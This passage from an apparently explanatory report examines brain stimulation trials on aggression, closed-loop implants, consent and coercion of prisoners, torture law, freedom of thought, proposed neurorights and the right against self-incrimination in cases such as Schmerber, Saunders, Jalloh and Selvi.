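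*Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a 2023 review, describes a 2018 trial in which Olivia Choy and colleagues randomly assigned 81 healthy adults to one session of real or sham stimulation. The next day, participants read one story about a physical assault and one about a sexual assault, and rated how likely they would be to do the same. Those who had received real stimulation gave lower ratings for both. They also judged the sexual assault to be more wrong than the sham group did, which partly explained their lower rating for it.

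The trial also measured aggressive behaviour by letting participants stick pins into a virtual doll representing another person, and the two groups did not differ on this measure. The trial therefore shows a change in what healthy people said they would do in an imagined situation, a day after one session. It can't show that stimulation would prevent physical violence by people who are prone to it.

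The Spanish study did involve violent men. *Spain halts electric shock experiment on violent prisoners* (Davies and Rodriguez, 2019) reports that it began at Huelva prison in 2016 and that 41 inmates took part in the first phase. Fifteen of the prisoners were serving sentences for murder. In *Bilateral Prefrontal Cortex Anodal tDCS Effects on Self-reported Aggressiveness*, Molero-Chamizo, Martín Riquel and colleagues (2019) gave prisoners real or sham stimulation for 15 minutes a day over three days, at 1.5 milliamps. The men filled in a questionnaire about their own aggressiveness before and afterwards.

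Real stimulation reduced the scores for anger and for physical and verbal aggression, and among the murderers it also reduced hostility. *Modulating Behavioural and Self-Reported Aggression with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* reports very large effects, with a Cohen's d of 1.24 for physical aggression and 1.11 for verbal aggression. But nobody measured the men's behaviour, and prisoners have an obvious reason to describe themselves as calmer. The sham group had the same reason, so this can't by itself explain the difference. However, the study was single-blind, and researchers who knew which men were getting the real current could have unintentionally revealed it.

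The team planned a second phase in March 2019 to address some of the first study's limitations, and it might have shown whether the first result was real. Spain's Interior Ministry called it off the day after New Scientist published details of the research. Prison officials and a university ethics committee had approved the study, but a ministry spokesman said that the previous government had given permission and that the ministry was suspending it as a precaution, according to The Local's *Spain halts experiment on violent inmates using brain zapping to curb aggression* (2019). The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The ethics of gently electrifying prisoners' brains* (2019) found the ministry's reasoning unclear and suggested that concern about appearances may have played a part.

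Later evidence makes that result look doubtful. Choy and two colleagues ran a further trial with three daily sessions and 88 healthy adults. Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, pooled 25 sham-controlled experiments on anger and aggression. They had predicted a reduction but found no overall effect. The average was −0.03 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Separate analyses of three prefrontal areas found no effect either.

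Denson and colleagues caution that most of the experiments were too small to detect modest effects. Some forms of stimulation may also make people more aggressive. Of five studies that used magnetic or electrical stimulation on one prefrontal area, two reported less aggression and two reported more. *Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation* (Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2026) is part of continuing work to aim the current better, but no stimulation treatment has been proven for use in prisons.

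### Implants that respond to the brain

Epilepsy implants that detect a seizure and respond with a pulse are called **closed-loop devices**. Lawyers and ethicists have discussed whether a similar implant could detect that an offender was about to lose his temper and calm him down before he hurt anyone.

Preventing an assault with brain stimulation is much harder than stopping a seizure. A seizure has a distinctive electrical pattern, and doctors can often find where in the brain it starts. Nobody has identified an equivalent signal for an assault. Anger would be a poor signal because people are angry far more often than they are violent, and their anger is sometimes justified. A device that reacted to anger would stimulate a man during an argument with his landlord as readily as before a fight.

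Closed-loop implants for offenders and sentences of compulsory stimulation exist only as proposals. Neuroprediction and tDCS for aggression are experimental. Researchers have tested both on prisoners, but neither is part of normal practice in courts or prisons. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* suggested in 2020 that AI-based neuroprediction would probably become available "in the near future". In 2026, Haveman and colleagues still described the main use of neurotechnology in criminal justice as diagnosing conditions such as brain damage.

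### Two prisoners and the proposed ban

If a prison offers a man release a year early for completing a course of tDCS, whether the offer is coercive depends largely on what happens if he refuses. If he would still leave on the same date as he would have without the programme, the prison has given him an extra option. But if the parole board would have released him a year early anyway and now requires stimulation, refusing keeps him in prison for another year, and it would be odd to call his choice free.

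Even the more generous version could become coercive over time. If judges know that most prisoners will earn a year off, they may start to pass longer sentences, and anyone who refuses would then serve extra time. To run such a scheme honestly, a government would need to publish how long people who refuse stay in prison.

Guterres's consent rule would require the prison to tell the man about the risks. The prison should also tell him that the pooled trials found no effect. He might well accept anyway, because he wants early release and doesn't care about the treatment. The state would then be shortening his sentence in return for a treatment that probably makes nobody safer, which is a good reason to reject the scheme even if he consents freely. The prison also couldn't judge whether the treatment had worked by asking him if he felt less aggressive, because he would know that saying yes would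 get him released.

A woman serving a sentence for assault might ask the prison doctor for tDCS because her temper frightens her. If her release date doesn't depend on the treatment, the ban on coercion wouldn't apply, and a legislature should make sure the separate ban on "social control" doesn't apply either. Haveman and colleagues suggest that if neuromodulation proves effective, prisoners may even have a right to it, because the European Convention on Human Rights supports giving offenders a chance to reintegrate into society.

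A right to rehabilitation wouldn't oblige a doctor to provide a treatment that doesn't seem to work, but the woman could reasonably volunteer for a trial. The main safeguard would be to keep her participation and results from the parole board, because otherwise other prisoners would soon learn that asking for stimulation makes a good impression at a hearing.

An implant makes both cases more difficult. Guterres wants consent to be revocable. Someone can end a course of tDCS by taking off the pads, but removing an implant requires another operation. A prisoner could ask for the implant to be switched off, but that protects him only if he, or a doctor who answers to him, controls the switch.

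### When stimulation is torture or ill-treatment

The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or obtaining a confession. The definition covers only acts that an official commits or consents to, and it excludes suffering that comes only from lawful punishment. Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment is a broader category with a lower threshold. Article 7 of the Covenant forbids both, and states may not suspend it even in an emergency.

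Some uses of brain stimulation would clearly meet the definition of torture. *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture* (Andrew, 2025) warns that officials could in theory adapt magnetic or deep brain stimulation to cause psychological suffering or force confessions. Using an implant to terrify a suspect until he confessed would be torture, just as beating him would be. It would also be harder to prove because, as Andrew notes, such methods might leave no physical evidence.

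Forced tDCS is a less clear case. The current usually causes tingling or itching, far short of severe pain, so a single session would probably not be torture. It could still be degrading, especially if guards held a prisoner down while someone tried to change his temperament. Courts would consider how the staff treated him as well as the strength of the current.

Article 7 also specifically bans medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without their free consent. This is probably the strongest legal objection to compulsory tDCS for aggression, because a prisoner wouldn't have to prove that it hurt. A government could reply that it was treating him, not experimenting on him. European judges have accepted some forced treatment where doctors convincingly showed that it was medically necessary. But medical necessity would be hard to show for a method that had no overall effect in 25 experiments,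 given to a man who may not be ill.

The law is least certain about stimulation that works and doesn't hurt. Suppose an implant made an unwilling prisoner placid and fairly content. The surgery would be a serious violation, but he might not suffer from the stimulation itself, and the definition of torture requires suffering. Haveman and colleagues argue that human dignity forbids undermining a person's rational agency, and they connect this to the European Convention's ban on degrading treatment. I think most judges would agree in a case this extreme, but there is little case law. Andrew also thinks the torture convention may need clarification on psychological harm caused by neurotechnology.

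The right a court applies affects whether a state can justify stimulating an offender's brain. The European Convention on Human Rights protects bodily integrity as part of private life, but allows a state to interfere with it if this is necessary and proportionate for public safety or preventing crime. A government could argue that a few painless sessions of brain stimulation met that test. It could not use this argument to justify treatment that a court considered torture or degrading, because the Convention bans such treatment without exception.

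### Is prison worse?

There is a serious argument that stimulation could be kinder than prison. Prison separates people from their children, exposes them to violence and often leaves them less able to hold down a job. If a few 15-minute sessions could safely replace two years in prison, a ban on stimulation might protect a prisoner's brain but harm almost everything else he cares about. Some philosophers go further and ask why the state should need a prisoner's consent for a small intervention like stimulation when it can imprison him, which is much more harmful, without asking.

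The usual objection to stimulating offenders' brains is that prison restricts what people can do but leaves them free to think their sentence is unjust, while stimulation is meant to change the feelings and judgements that would lead them to object. This objection is strong against a permanent implant that makes people docile, but weaker against transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), whose effects, if any, are small and temporary. Prison also changes how people think and feel, often for the worse, so the two differ partly in whether the change is intended.

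A more practical reply is that governments might not use stimulation instead of prison. They could add it to existing sentences or use it on people they would otherwise have released, in which case it would spare nobody any time in prison. The comparison also assumes that the treatment works, but a dangerous man whom a court released after three sessions of current tDCS would still be dangerous.

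The harms of prison are therefore a good reason to fund careful trials with willing prisoners, and to let prisoners accept a treatment if one proves effective, but they don't justify forcing treatment on anyone. If a safe treatment could spare people years in prison, most would presumably agree to it, and the state would have little need to force the rest.

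## Freedom of thought, mental privacy and the dispute over new rights

A state may limit most human rights if it has a good enough reason. For example, a judge can let police search a house, even though this limits the owner's right to privacy. But some rights are absolute, which means no reason is good enough to limit them. Police may not torture a kidnapper, even to find the child they took. Whether a state could ever lawfully take a brain recording by force depends largely on which kind of right the recording would interfere with.

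### Privacy, thought and opinion in the Covenant

Three articles of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) are most relevant to the mind. Article 17 protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, which allows interference that is lawful and reasonable. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people practise a religion, for instance to protect public health, but the article contains no such exception for thought. Article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions "without interference", while allowing some restrictions on expressing them.

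The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 experts, monitors how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General comment No. 22* (1993), an official interpretation of article 18 of the Covenant, rules out "any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. *General comment No. 34* (2011) also rules out restrictions on the right to hold opinions.

Limiting a right is different from suspending it. Article 4 lets states suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The rights they must leave in force include those in article 18 but not those in articles 17 and 19. However, the Committee has decided that no emergency could make it necessary to suspend the right to hold opinions, which is part of article 19.

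| Right | May a state limit it? | May a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy (article 17) | Yes, if the interference is lawful and not arbitrary | Yes, as far as the emergency strictly requires |
| Freedom of thought (article 18) | No | No |
| Holding opinions (article 19) | No | No, according to the Committee |
| Expressing opinions (article 19) | Yes, by law and where necessary | Yes, as far as the emergency strictly requires |

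Suppose police are almost certain that a man has hidden a kidnapped girl, and they have a decoder good enough to find out where. If a brain recording only reveals data about his body, a judge could weigh the girl's life against an hour in a scanner, much as judges do with blood samples, and would probably order the scan. If it reveals his thoughts, the judge could not weigh the two at all, and the man could return to his cell without being scanned or saying anything.

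Many people, including many judges, would find that result hard to accept. Because a court can't make an exception to an absolute right, it can only avoid such a result by deciding that the right doesn't apply. The definition of "thought" therefore matters much more than the definition of "privacy", because a court can interpret privacy broadly and then limit the right to it.

Courts have done little to define freedom of thought. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the UN's first attempt to set out comprehensively what the right covers. Ahmed Shaheed wrote it as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to governments. He found that more than 100 national constitutions include the right but that judges hardly ever apply it. He noted that the Human Rights Committee had twice declined to consider freedom of thought after finding a violation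 of free expression, and that the European Court of Human Rights also avoids the subject.

He found one possible exception, *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), in which the Committee considered a system that offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced political beliefs the state thought disloyal. Yong-Joo Kang refused and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. The Committee called the system coercive and found that it violated articles 18 and 19, read together with the Covenant's guarantee of equality. But it also remarked that South Korea had not shown the system to be necessary for any permitted purpose, which shouldn't matter if the right is absolute.

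### Does forced decoding violate freedom of thought?

The case against forcing a decoder on a suspect has four premises:

1. Freedom of thought is absolute.
2. It includes a right not to be compelled to reveal one's thoughts.
3. A decoder that works reveals thoughts.
4. Using it on an unwilling suspect compels the suspect to reveal them.

If all four are true, no public interest can justify forced decoding, including saving the kidnapped girl.

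The easiest premise to defend is that freedom of thought is absolute, because both the Covenant's text and the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation support it. The right not to reveal one's thoughts also has good authority, since the Committee wrote in 1993 that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". But it based this on article 17 and on the part of article 18 that forbids coercion in matters of religion or belief. A government could argue that a right derived from article 17 is a privacy right, with the usual exceptions. The Committee put the sentence right after one about unconditional protection, which suggests that it meant the right to be absolute, though it didn't say so. Shaheed infers that "mental privacy" is a core part of freedom of thought, but he presents it as one of four possible attributes of the right, not as settled law.

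A more serious difficulty is that courts compel people to reveal their thoughts every day. A summoned witness must say what she saw, and often what she believed or intended at the time. Article 14 of the Covenant gives defendants the right to obtain the attendance and examination of witnesses, so the drafters can't have regarded ordinary testimony as a violation of article 18.

The premise therefore needs to be narrowed to a ban on extracting a person's thoughts in a way that bypasses their control over what they disclose. A witness can choose her words, keep back whatever nobody asks about, and refuse to answer if she accepts the penalty. A good enough decoder would take those choices away. The narrower premise still rules out forced decoding, but it doesn't make every summons to testify a human rights violation.

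The premise that a decoder reveals thoughts is harder to assess because international law doesn't define thought. Some scholars told Shaheed that the drafters left the word vague so that its meaning could develop with science. Nita Farahany, an American law professor, applies the word only to mental products with rich content and excludes emotions and preferences. Others object that emotions are part of thinking because they influence the conclusions people reach. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a fairly broad view in the few cases where it has had to address the question, suggesting that thoughts could include an intention to vote for a party and the choice of a child's name.

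It makes more sense to read article 18 as protecting thoughts themselves, and not only as protecting people from being forced to report them. Someone might object that a suspect in a scanner isn't compelled to reveal anything, because he says nothing and the state measures him, as it does when it takes his fingerprints. But then police would violate his freedom of thought if they threatened him until he told them what he was thinking, and not if they used a machine to take the same information directly.

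The argument holds for a working decoder, but no current decoder could read the kidnapper's mind. Two other parts of the right matter more for the technology that police and prisons could use now.

States may not punish people for their thoughts, and Shaheed argues that a state can violate this rule even if it misidentifies those thoughts. *General Comment No. 34* supports this, since it forbids impairing anyone's rights because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions". A prison that held a man longer because software wrongly found extremist sympathies in his EEG would therefore violate article 19.

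Shaheed's examples of worrying uses include Aditi Sharma's conviction in India. This isn't a very good example of punishing thought, because the court punished Sharma for murder, and the BEOS test was bad evidence that she had committed it. Neuroprediction is a better example. If a parole board holds a prisoner for another year because a scan suggests violent impulses, he loses his freedom over something he hasn't done. The government would reply that it is detaining him for public safety, not punishing him for his impulses, and it already gives that answer when it relies on ordinary risk scores.

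States also may not **alter people's thoughts** in certain ways. Shaheed calls one of these modification, which means changing someone's thoughts by acting directly on the brain's chemistry or function without free and informed consent. Compulsory stimulation to make an offender less aggressive would seem to count, at least if it worked, and the state could not then justify it on grounds of public safety.

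But the Human Rights Committee accepts forced psychiatric treatment as a last resort, when necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm. Antipsychotic drugs are meant to change how people think. So either the Committee doesn't regard such treatment as interfering with freedom of thought, or the right has an unwritten exception. One person told Shaheed that treating delusions restores freedom of thought. That may be true of a patient who believes the neighbours are poisoning her, but a government could easily say the same about an angry prisoner.

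### Recognition, fatigue, inner speech and diaries

Suppose police make a man take a recognition test, and the voltage rises when he sees a photograph of the murder weapon. The response barely counts as a thought on Farahany's definition because it has almost no content. It is also automatic. Shaheed mentions the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, largely unconscious thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and recognising an object is among the fastest kinds of thinking. A judge might reasonably compare the response to sweating, especially as examiners can run much the same test by measuring sweat.

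However, each reliable yes-or-no answer halves the number of possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one possibility from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An examiner who kept dividing a map in half and asking which half the suspect recognised could find a grave without decoding any words. Real recognition tests are far too unreliable for this, but a rule that covered only rich content would protect very little once the tests improved.

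Police also care about the voltage only because it indicates what the man knows. It would be more consistent to treat a forced recognition test as an attempt to reveal thought, and to accept that a forced test based on sweating is one too. Inside BCI reports that India's Supreme Court treated forced polygraphs and forced brain-wave tests alike in 2010, though the court relied on the protection against self-incrimination.

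A **fatigue reading** is different because tiredness, unlike a belief or a memory, isn't about anything. If a lorry driver kills a cyclist, police may want the recording from a headband his employer uses to detect drowsiness. Tiredness resembles having alcohol in the blood, and police in most countries can take a breath sample without anyone invoking freedom of thought. Article 17 seems the right article to apply, so a warrant could be enough.

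Other readings of a person's general state can reveal something close to an opinion. A device might, for example, measure how angry a prisoner becomes when he sees a photograph of the president. The driver's headband also records voltages that different software could analyse for other purposes, so a file that provides only bodily data today might provide evidence of thought in ten years. A judge who issues a warrant for such a file should specify which analysis the police may run and make them delete the rest of the data.

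The clearest case is decoded inner speech. If a decoder recovered the words "I should have burned the coat" that a suspect was saying only to himself, every definition of thought that Shaheed discusses would cover them, and no warrant could authorise taking them by force.

Speech implants complicate the distinction between thought and expression because the same electrodes may pick up both. If a woman uses her implant to threaten someone, the threat is expression and the state may punish it, but the same words said silently to herself are thought. If a bad decoder turns noise into a fluent confession, police haven't revealed the suspect's thoughts, so a rule against revealing thoughts may not cover what they did. The law would also have to forbid attempts to reveal them.

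The last case is a **diary**, which police can seize with a warrant even though it may reveal far more about its owner's mind than a voltage does. Some of the people Shaheed consulted argue that diaries, notebooks and search histories are part of a person's thinking and not just a record of it. Shaheed is wary of this idea, noting that absolute protection for such things would cause complications in the justice system and that the right to privacy already gives them limited protection. It would be strange if police could never read a notebook in which someone had planned a bombing.

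A government could respond by asking why a brain signal deserves more protection than a diary. The best answer is probably that people don't choose to produce brain responses and can't stop thinking to keep their thoughts private. A diarist chooses to write her thoughts down, knowing that someone may find them, and can stop if she worries about what they might reveal.

That answer works less well for people who have little choice. Shaheed cites research on people with dementia who use their phones as a substitute for memory and do not mean to share anything. Taking such a phone may be closer to searching someone's memory than to reading their letters.

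German courts have had to draw this line in murder cases. In 1989 the Federal Constitutional Court split four to four over whether judges could use a defendant's private notes, so his conviction stood. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice refused to admit a recording of a suspect talking to himself alone in a hospital room. The difference makes some sense if control is what matters, because a man muttering to himself hasn't decided to tell anyone or to keep a record.

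### The proposals for neurorights

People who agree about all of these cases may still disagree about whether the law needs new rights to deal with them. Two proposals have shaped the debate. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, then both at universities in Switzerland, made the first in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). They argued for four rights:

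- **Cognitive liberty** is the freedom to decide whether to use neurotechnology on one's own mind, and above all to refuse when others try to impose it.
- **Mental privacy** protects people against others collecting or using information from their brains without consent.
- **Mental integrity** protects people against unauthorised manipulation of their brain activity that harms them.
- **Psychological continuity** protects a person's identity against changes that others make without consent, even if the changes do no obvious harm.

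Mental integrity and psychological continuity are easy to confuse. If a hacker took over a patient's deep brain stimulator and used it to cause her pain, he would violate her mental integrity. If he used it to make her more trusting, he would violate her psychological continuity, even if she felt well and enjoyed the change.

The other proposal comes from Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University who chairs the Neurorights Foundation. Yuste led a group of scientists and ethicists who set out their concerns in the journal *Nature* in 2017, and the foundation later turned these into five rights:

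- **Mental privacy** would keep neural data private and tightly regulate any sale of it.
- **Personal identity** would forbid technology that disrupts a person's sense of self.
- **Free will** would give people ultimate control over their own decisions, without hidden manipulation by neurotechnology.
- **Fair access to mental augmentation** would make devices that improve memory or other abilities available on just terms.
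- **Protection from bias** would require developers to prevent discrimination by the algorithms in neurotechnology.

The two lists overlap less than their shared name suggests. Ienca and Andorno's rights mostly protect the mind from interference by others. The foundation's list also includes a claim to a share of future technology and a rule about software design, neither of which has much to do with a suspect in a police station.

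*International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) makes the Neurorights Foundation's legal case that existing human rights law does not protect people sufficiently. Some who see such gaps do not want new treaties. The foundation itself describes its work at the UN partly as helping to "clarify and further interpret international law", which many of its critics also want.

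### Vague, inflated or unnecessary?

The best-known critic is Jan Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he argued that governments should not adopt the foundation's proposed rights and that campaigners should stop lobbying for them. He had earlier argued for a human right to mental self-determination himself, and he made a submission to Shaheed's inquiry.

One of his objections is that the proposed rights are too vague. Under guidelines the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986, new human rights texts should be precise enough to create identifiable and practicable obligations. A right to free will does badly by this standard, because philosophers have argued for centuries about whether free will exists, and a government that wanted to respect the right would have to guess what it required. Diego Borbón and Luisa Borbón made a similar complaint in *A Critical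 Perspective on NeuroRights* (2021). Personal identity isn't much clearer, since a long marriage or a long prison sentence can change a person more than most brain implants do.

Defenders of the new rights can reply that "thought" has no agreed definition either, and that judges defined privacy one case at a time. That is a fair defence of mental privacy, because most people can recognise a clear violation of it, but not of a right to free will, which has no equally clear central case. The vagueness of an existing right is also a poor reason to add a new one.

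Another objection is **inflation**. If every new technology led to new human rights, people might take all human rights less seriously, including the ban on torture. This objection applies most clearly to the proposed right to fair access to mental augmentation. Many people with epilepsy still can't get cheap drugs that doctors have used for decades, and it would be odd to declare a human right to memory-enhancing implants first.

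Ienca and Andorno anticipated this objection and pointed to genetics, where UNESCO adopted declarations in 1997 and 2003 that dealt with new threats such as the misuse of genetic data. The precedent shows that human rights standards can adapt to a new science. But those declarations aren't treaties, and they largely apply familiar ideas such as privacy, consent and non-discrimination to genes. A critic of neurorights could accept a similar declaration on the brain.

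Bublitz also accuses the foundation of **neuroexceptionalism**, the assumption that information deserves special treatment because it comes from the brain. A phone can reveal its owner's religion, illnesses and affairs more reliably than any headset. Supporters of special protection reply that people have some control over what they type but almost none over their brain signals, and can't know what future software will find in those signals. This is a good reason for strong protection, but it isn't unique to the brain. People also can't control their DNA or the small facial movements that some companies claim to read as emotions.

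The most important objection for criminal justice is that new rights would duplicate existing ones. Nora Hertz argued in *Neurorights – Do We Need New Human Rights?* (2023) that courts could interpret freedom of thought to cover much of what the proposals are meant to achieve. Article 26 of the Covenant already forbids discrimination, which covers at least some bias. Shaheed notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights and the constitutions of Serbia and Switzerland already protect mental integrity. *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, a Geneva Academy audit, likewise examines the risks through six areas of human rights, including freedom of thought, privacy, and mental and bodily integrity.

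Duplicating a right can do harm if the new version is weaker. Ienca and Andorno acknowledged that most human rights, including privacy, allow some limits. If states adopted a right to mental privacy with the usual exceptions for preventing crime, a government could argue that this more specific right applied and that the exception allowed it to decode a suspect's thoughts. The suspect would then have less protection than under article 18 alone.

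The best reply is that the existing rights have so far had very little effect. Shaheed quotes Bublitz's own submission, which describes freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application". Shaheed also found that courts had not yet explained what mental integrity means in the instruments that mention it. A prisoner facing compulsory stimulation in 2026 would have to persuade a judge to be almost the first to apply these rights to the brain. If there were a new right, the judge would at least know that lawmakers had considered the problem.

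This is a strong argument for action, but it doesn't show that a new right is the action to take. Shaheed asked the UN's human rights bodies to clarify freedom of thought, including through a general comment. The Human Rights Committee could write one without persuading any government to ratify a treaty, and freedom of thought is already an absolute right. Governments can ignore a general comment, just as they can decline to ratify a treaty.

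The proposed right to psychological continuity probably has the best claim to fill a gap in existing law, because the ban on torture may not cover an implant that makes an unwilling prisoner docile and content. Courts haven't yet adopted Shaheed's concept of modification, which would cover such an implant. The foundation's proposed rights to free will and fair access have much weaker claims, and dropping them would make the rest of its programme easier to defend.

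### Which side does the 2026 report favour?

Guterres's wording mostly favours people who want to apply existing rights. As Inside BCI reports it, the recommendation against torture and social control refers to "the rights to freedom of thought and opinion", which are articles 18 and 19. The recommendation on neural data treats brain recordings as a matter of data protection. The rights Fuentes Julio listed for the Third Committee are all existing rights too. In Inside BCI's account, Guterres does not ask states to create a neuroright in any of the five recommendations on coercion, abuse, consent, evidence and data.

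Some of his language, however, supports the case for new rights. Global Issues quotes the report as calling neural data "uniquely sensitive personal data". If neural data are unique, and not just very sensitive, the usual rules may not be enough, which is a central claim of the neurorights campaign. His 2023 message to UNESCO used the campaign's terms "mental privacy" and "mental integrity", though he didn't call for new rights. Both sides can quote his 2021 phrase about "updating or clarifying" human rights standards.

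Ienca's comment on the report is also hard to classify. He told the New York Times that the issue is no longer only the classic ways in which people invoke freedom of thought, according to the translation in Folha de S.Paulo. The article also cites human rights activists who think the report broadens freedom of thought, traditionally focused on expression, to include keeping one's most private ideas secret. The Human Rights Committee had already written in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts, but applying the idea in detail to police, courts and prisons is newer. Ienca proposed new rights in 2017. His comment to the Times describes the change in terms of an old right, but one sentence in a newspaper isn't enough to conclude that he has changed his mind.

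Guterres's choice of words is better evidence of what he thought states would agree to than of what he thinks the law will eventually need, so it does not show that he rejects neurorights. The General Assembly asked him about safeguards in the justice system, and even if he privately supported a new treaty, he might have thought this the wrong place to propose one. Existing rights are also easier to recommend because most governments have already accepted them.

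His main recommendation also makes part of the dispute less urgent. He asks states to ban *all* compulsory use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice, so a court applying such a ban wouldn't have to decide whether a recognition response is a thought. But the ban would be wider than article 18 requires. Police could make a lorry driver take a breath test after a crash, but they couldn't make him wear a headband that detects fatigue, even if it worked well and revealed nothing else. A legislature that wanted to allow the headband would need to write an exception, and to keep it narrow it would have to define what counts as a thought.

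## Self-incrimination and consent in custody

A court can avoid defining "thought" by asking whether a brain test forces a suspect to give evidence against himself. Article 14 of the Covenant gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right not to be "compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". Judges have far more experience with this right than with freedom of thought, and India's ban on forced brain tests rests mainly on a similar right in its constitution.

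In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, his 2010 judgment for India's Supreme Court, Chief Justice Balakrishnan gave two reasons for the right against self-incrimination. People often say false things under pressure, and police who can force a suspect to talk have less reason to look for other evidence. Indian judges still quote a remark from a Victorian history of criminal law that some officers would rather sit in the shade rubbing red pepper into a suspect's eyes than go out in the sun to investigate.

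Critics of the right complain that it protects guilty people. Some also find it inconsistent to protect the privacy of a suspect's mind while letting courts make people testify in civil cases and letting police take a suspect's blood by force.

### Testimony and blood

In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court considered whether the right against self-incrimination covers blood samples. Armando Schmerber was in hospital after a car crash when a police officer had a doctor take his blood against his will. The sample showed that he had been drinking, and a court convicted him of drunk driving. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, because the right covers "testimonial" or "communicative" evidence and blood is neither. Police can also make a suspect give fingerprints or stand in a line-up.

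Both of Balakrishnan's reasons fit this distinction fairly well. Threats can make a man confess falsely, but they can't put alcohol in his blood. And he can give blood without telling the police anything he knows.

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996). Government inspectors had made Ernest Saunders, the former head of the brewer Guinness, answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The Court found that this made his trial unfair. But it said the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't cover material that "has an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as breath, blood, urine or documents that police seize with a warrant.

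A scan that shows a brain injury is much like a blood sample under either ruling. A recognition test is harder to classify. The suspect says nothing and doesn't choose to react, so his response resembles a blood sample. But police want it only because it indicates what he knows, which makes it resemble testimony.

Justice William Brennan anticipated the problem in *Schmerber*. He wrote that lie detector tests may draw out "responses which are essentially testimonial", and that forcing someone to take one would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment", which contains the US constitutional right against self-incrimination. The case was about a blood test, though, so this remark doesn't bind other judges.

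The test in *Saunders* is ambiguous because "independent of the will" could mean two things. If it means that the suspect can't control the evidence, police may record his brain's response to a photograph of the murder weapon, since he can't easily prevent it. If it means that the evidence exists whether or not anyone forces him to do something, they may not record it. A driver's blood contains alcohol before the officer arrives, but the suspect's brain doesn't respond to the photograph until an examiner shows it to him. A government could reply that the memory already existed, but so did the memories that Saunders described to the inspectors, so this reply would also justify forcing people to talk.

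The worry about false evidence is another reason to treat recognition as testimony. If a detective mentions arsenic during questioning, the suspect will remember it, and a later brain test may detect that memory. Questioning can therefore contaminate a brain test, much as it can produce a false confession, whereas it can't change anyone's DNA.

Balakrishnan cited two American theories that would protect the suspect. Michael Pardo argues that lie detector results are testimonial because they are evidence of what a defendant knows or would say if he testified truthfully. Ronald Allen and Kristin Mace think the right covers the "substantive results of cognition", meaning what people know and work out, but not simple reactions such as fear or hunger. Under their theory, police could not force a lorry driver to take a recognition test, or a polygraph if they used his bodily reactions to infer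 what he knew, but they could probably measure how drowsy he was. Protection would then depend on what investigators infer from a recording, whichever instrument they use.

This is a sensible way to draw the line, but few courts have had to decide where to draw it. In December 2025, Andrew still listed the choice between testimony and physical evidence as a question that courts may need to settle.

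Even if a court chose "physical evidence", police could not use unlimited force to get it. In *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), police had seen a suspected drug dealer swallow a small bag. Four officers held him down while a doctor pushed a tube through his nose and gave him drugs to make him vomit. He brought up about a fifth of a gram of cocaine. The European Court called this inhuman and degrading treatment and found that using the cocaine as evidence made his trial unfair. It also said it would have been prepared to find a breach of the right against self-incrimination, although a bag of cocaine exists independently of anyone's will.

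In *Jalloh* the Court considered how much force the police used, how serious the crime was, what safeguards existed and how prosecutors used the evidence. An EEG cap is much gentler than the stomach tube used in that case, and murder is more serious than the small-scale cocaine dealing involved. A government could therefore argue that a forced EEG passes this test, at least if officers don't have to hold the suspect's head still. The Court said that the public interest can't justify destroying the essence of the right, but a rule that treats the brain response as testimony would protect a suspect better.

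### Selvi v. State of Karnataka

India's Supreme Court adopted such a rule on 5 May 2010, when it decided a group of appeals about three techniques that police were using without consent:

- **Narcoanalysis** uses an injection of sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic, to put a person into a trance. A forensic psychologist then asks questions.
- **The polygraph** measures changes in breathing, blood pressure, pulse and sweating during questioning.
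- **The Brain Electrical Activation Profile (BEAP)**, as the judgment describes it, is a recognition test based on the P300.

Courts were ordering these tests, often more than one for the same person. An examiner might use a polygraph or BEAP to check what someone had said while drugged during narcoanalysis. Lower courts had ruled that the polygraph and BEAP don't produce testimony because the results don't depend on spoken answers. They had also allowed narcoanalysis, reasoning that nobody knows in advance whether the answers will incriminate the person.

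The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Police rarely know in advance whether an answer will be incriminating, so the right would be worthless if their ignorance were an excuse. The law lets the person being questioned decide whether to risk giving an incriminating answer.

A 1961 precedent made the argument about spoken answers more difficult. The court had ruled that police could take fingerprints and handwriting samples, because being a witness means imparting personal knowledge through spoken or written statements. It had also said that such testimony depends on a person's will. A suspect taking a brain test makes no statement and may not be exercising their will.

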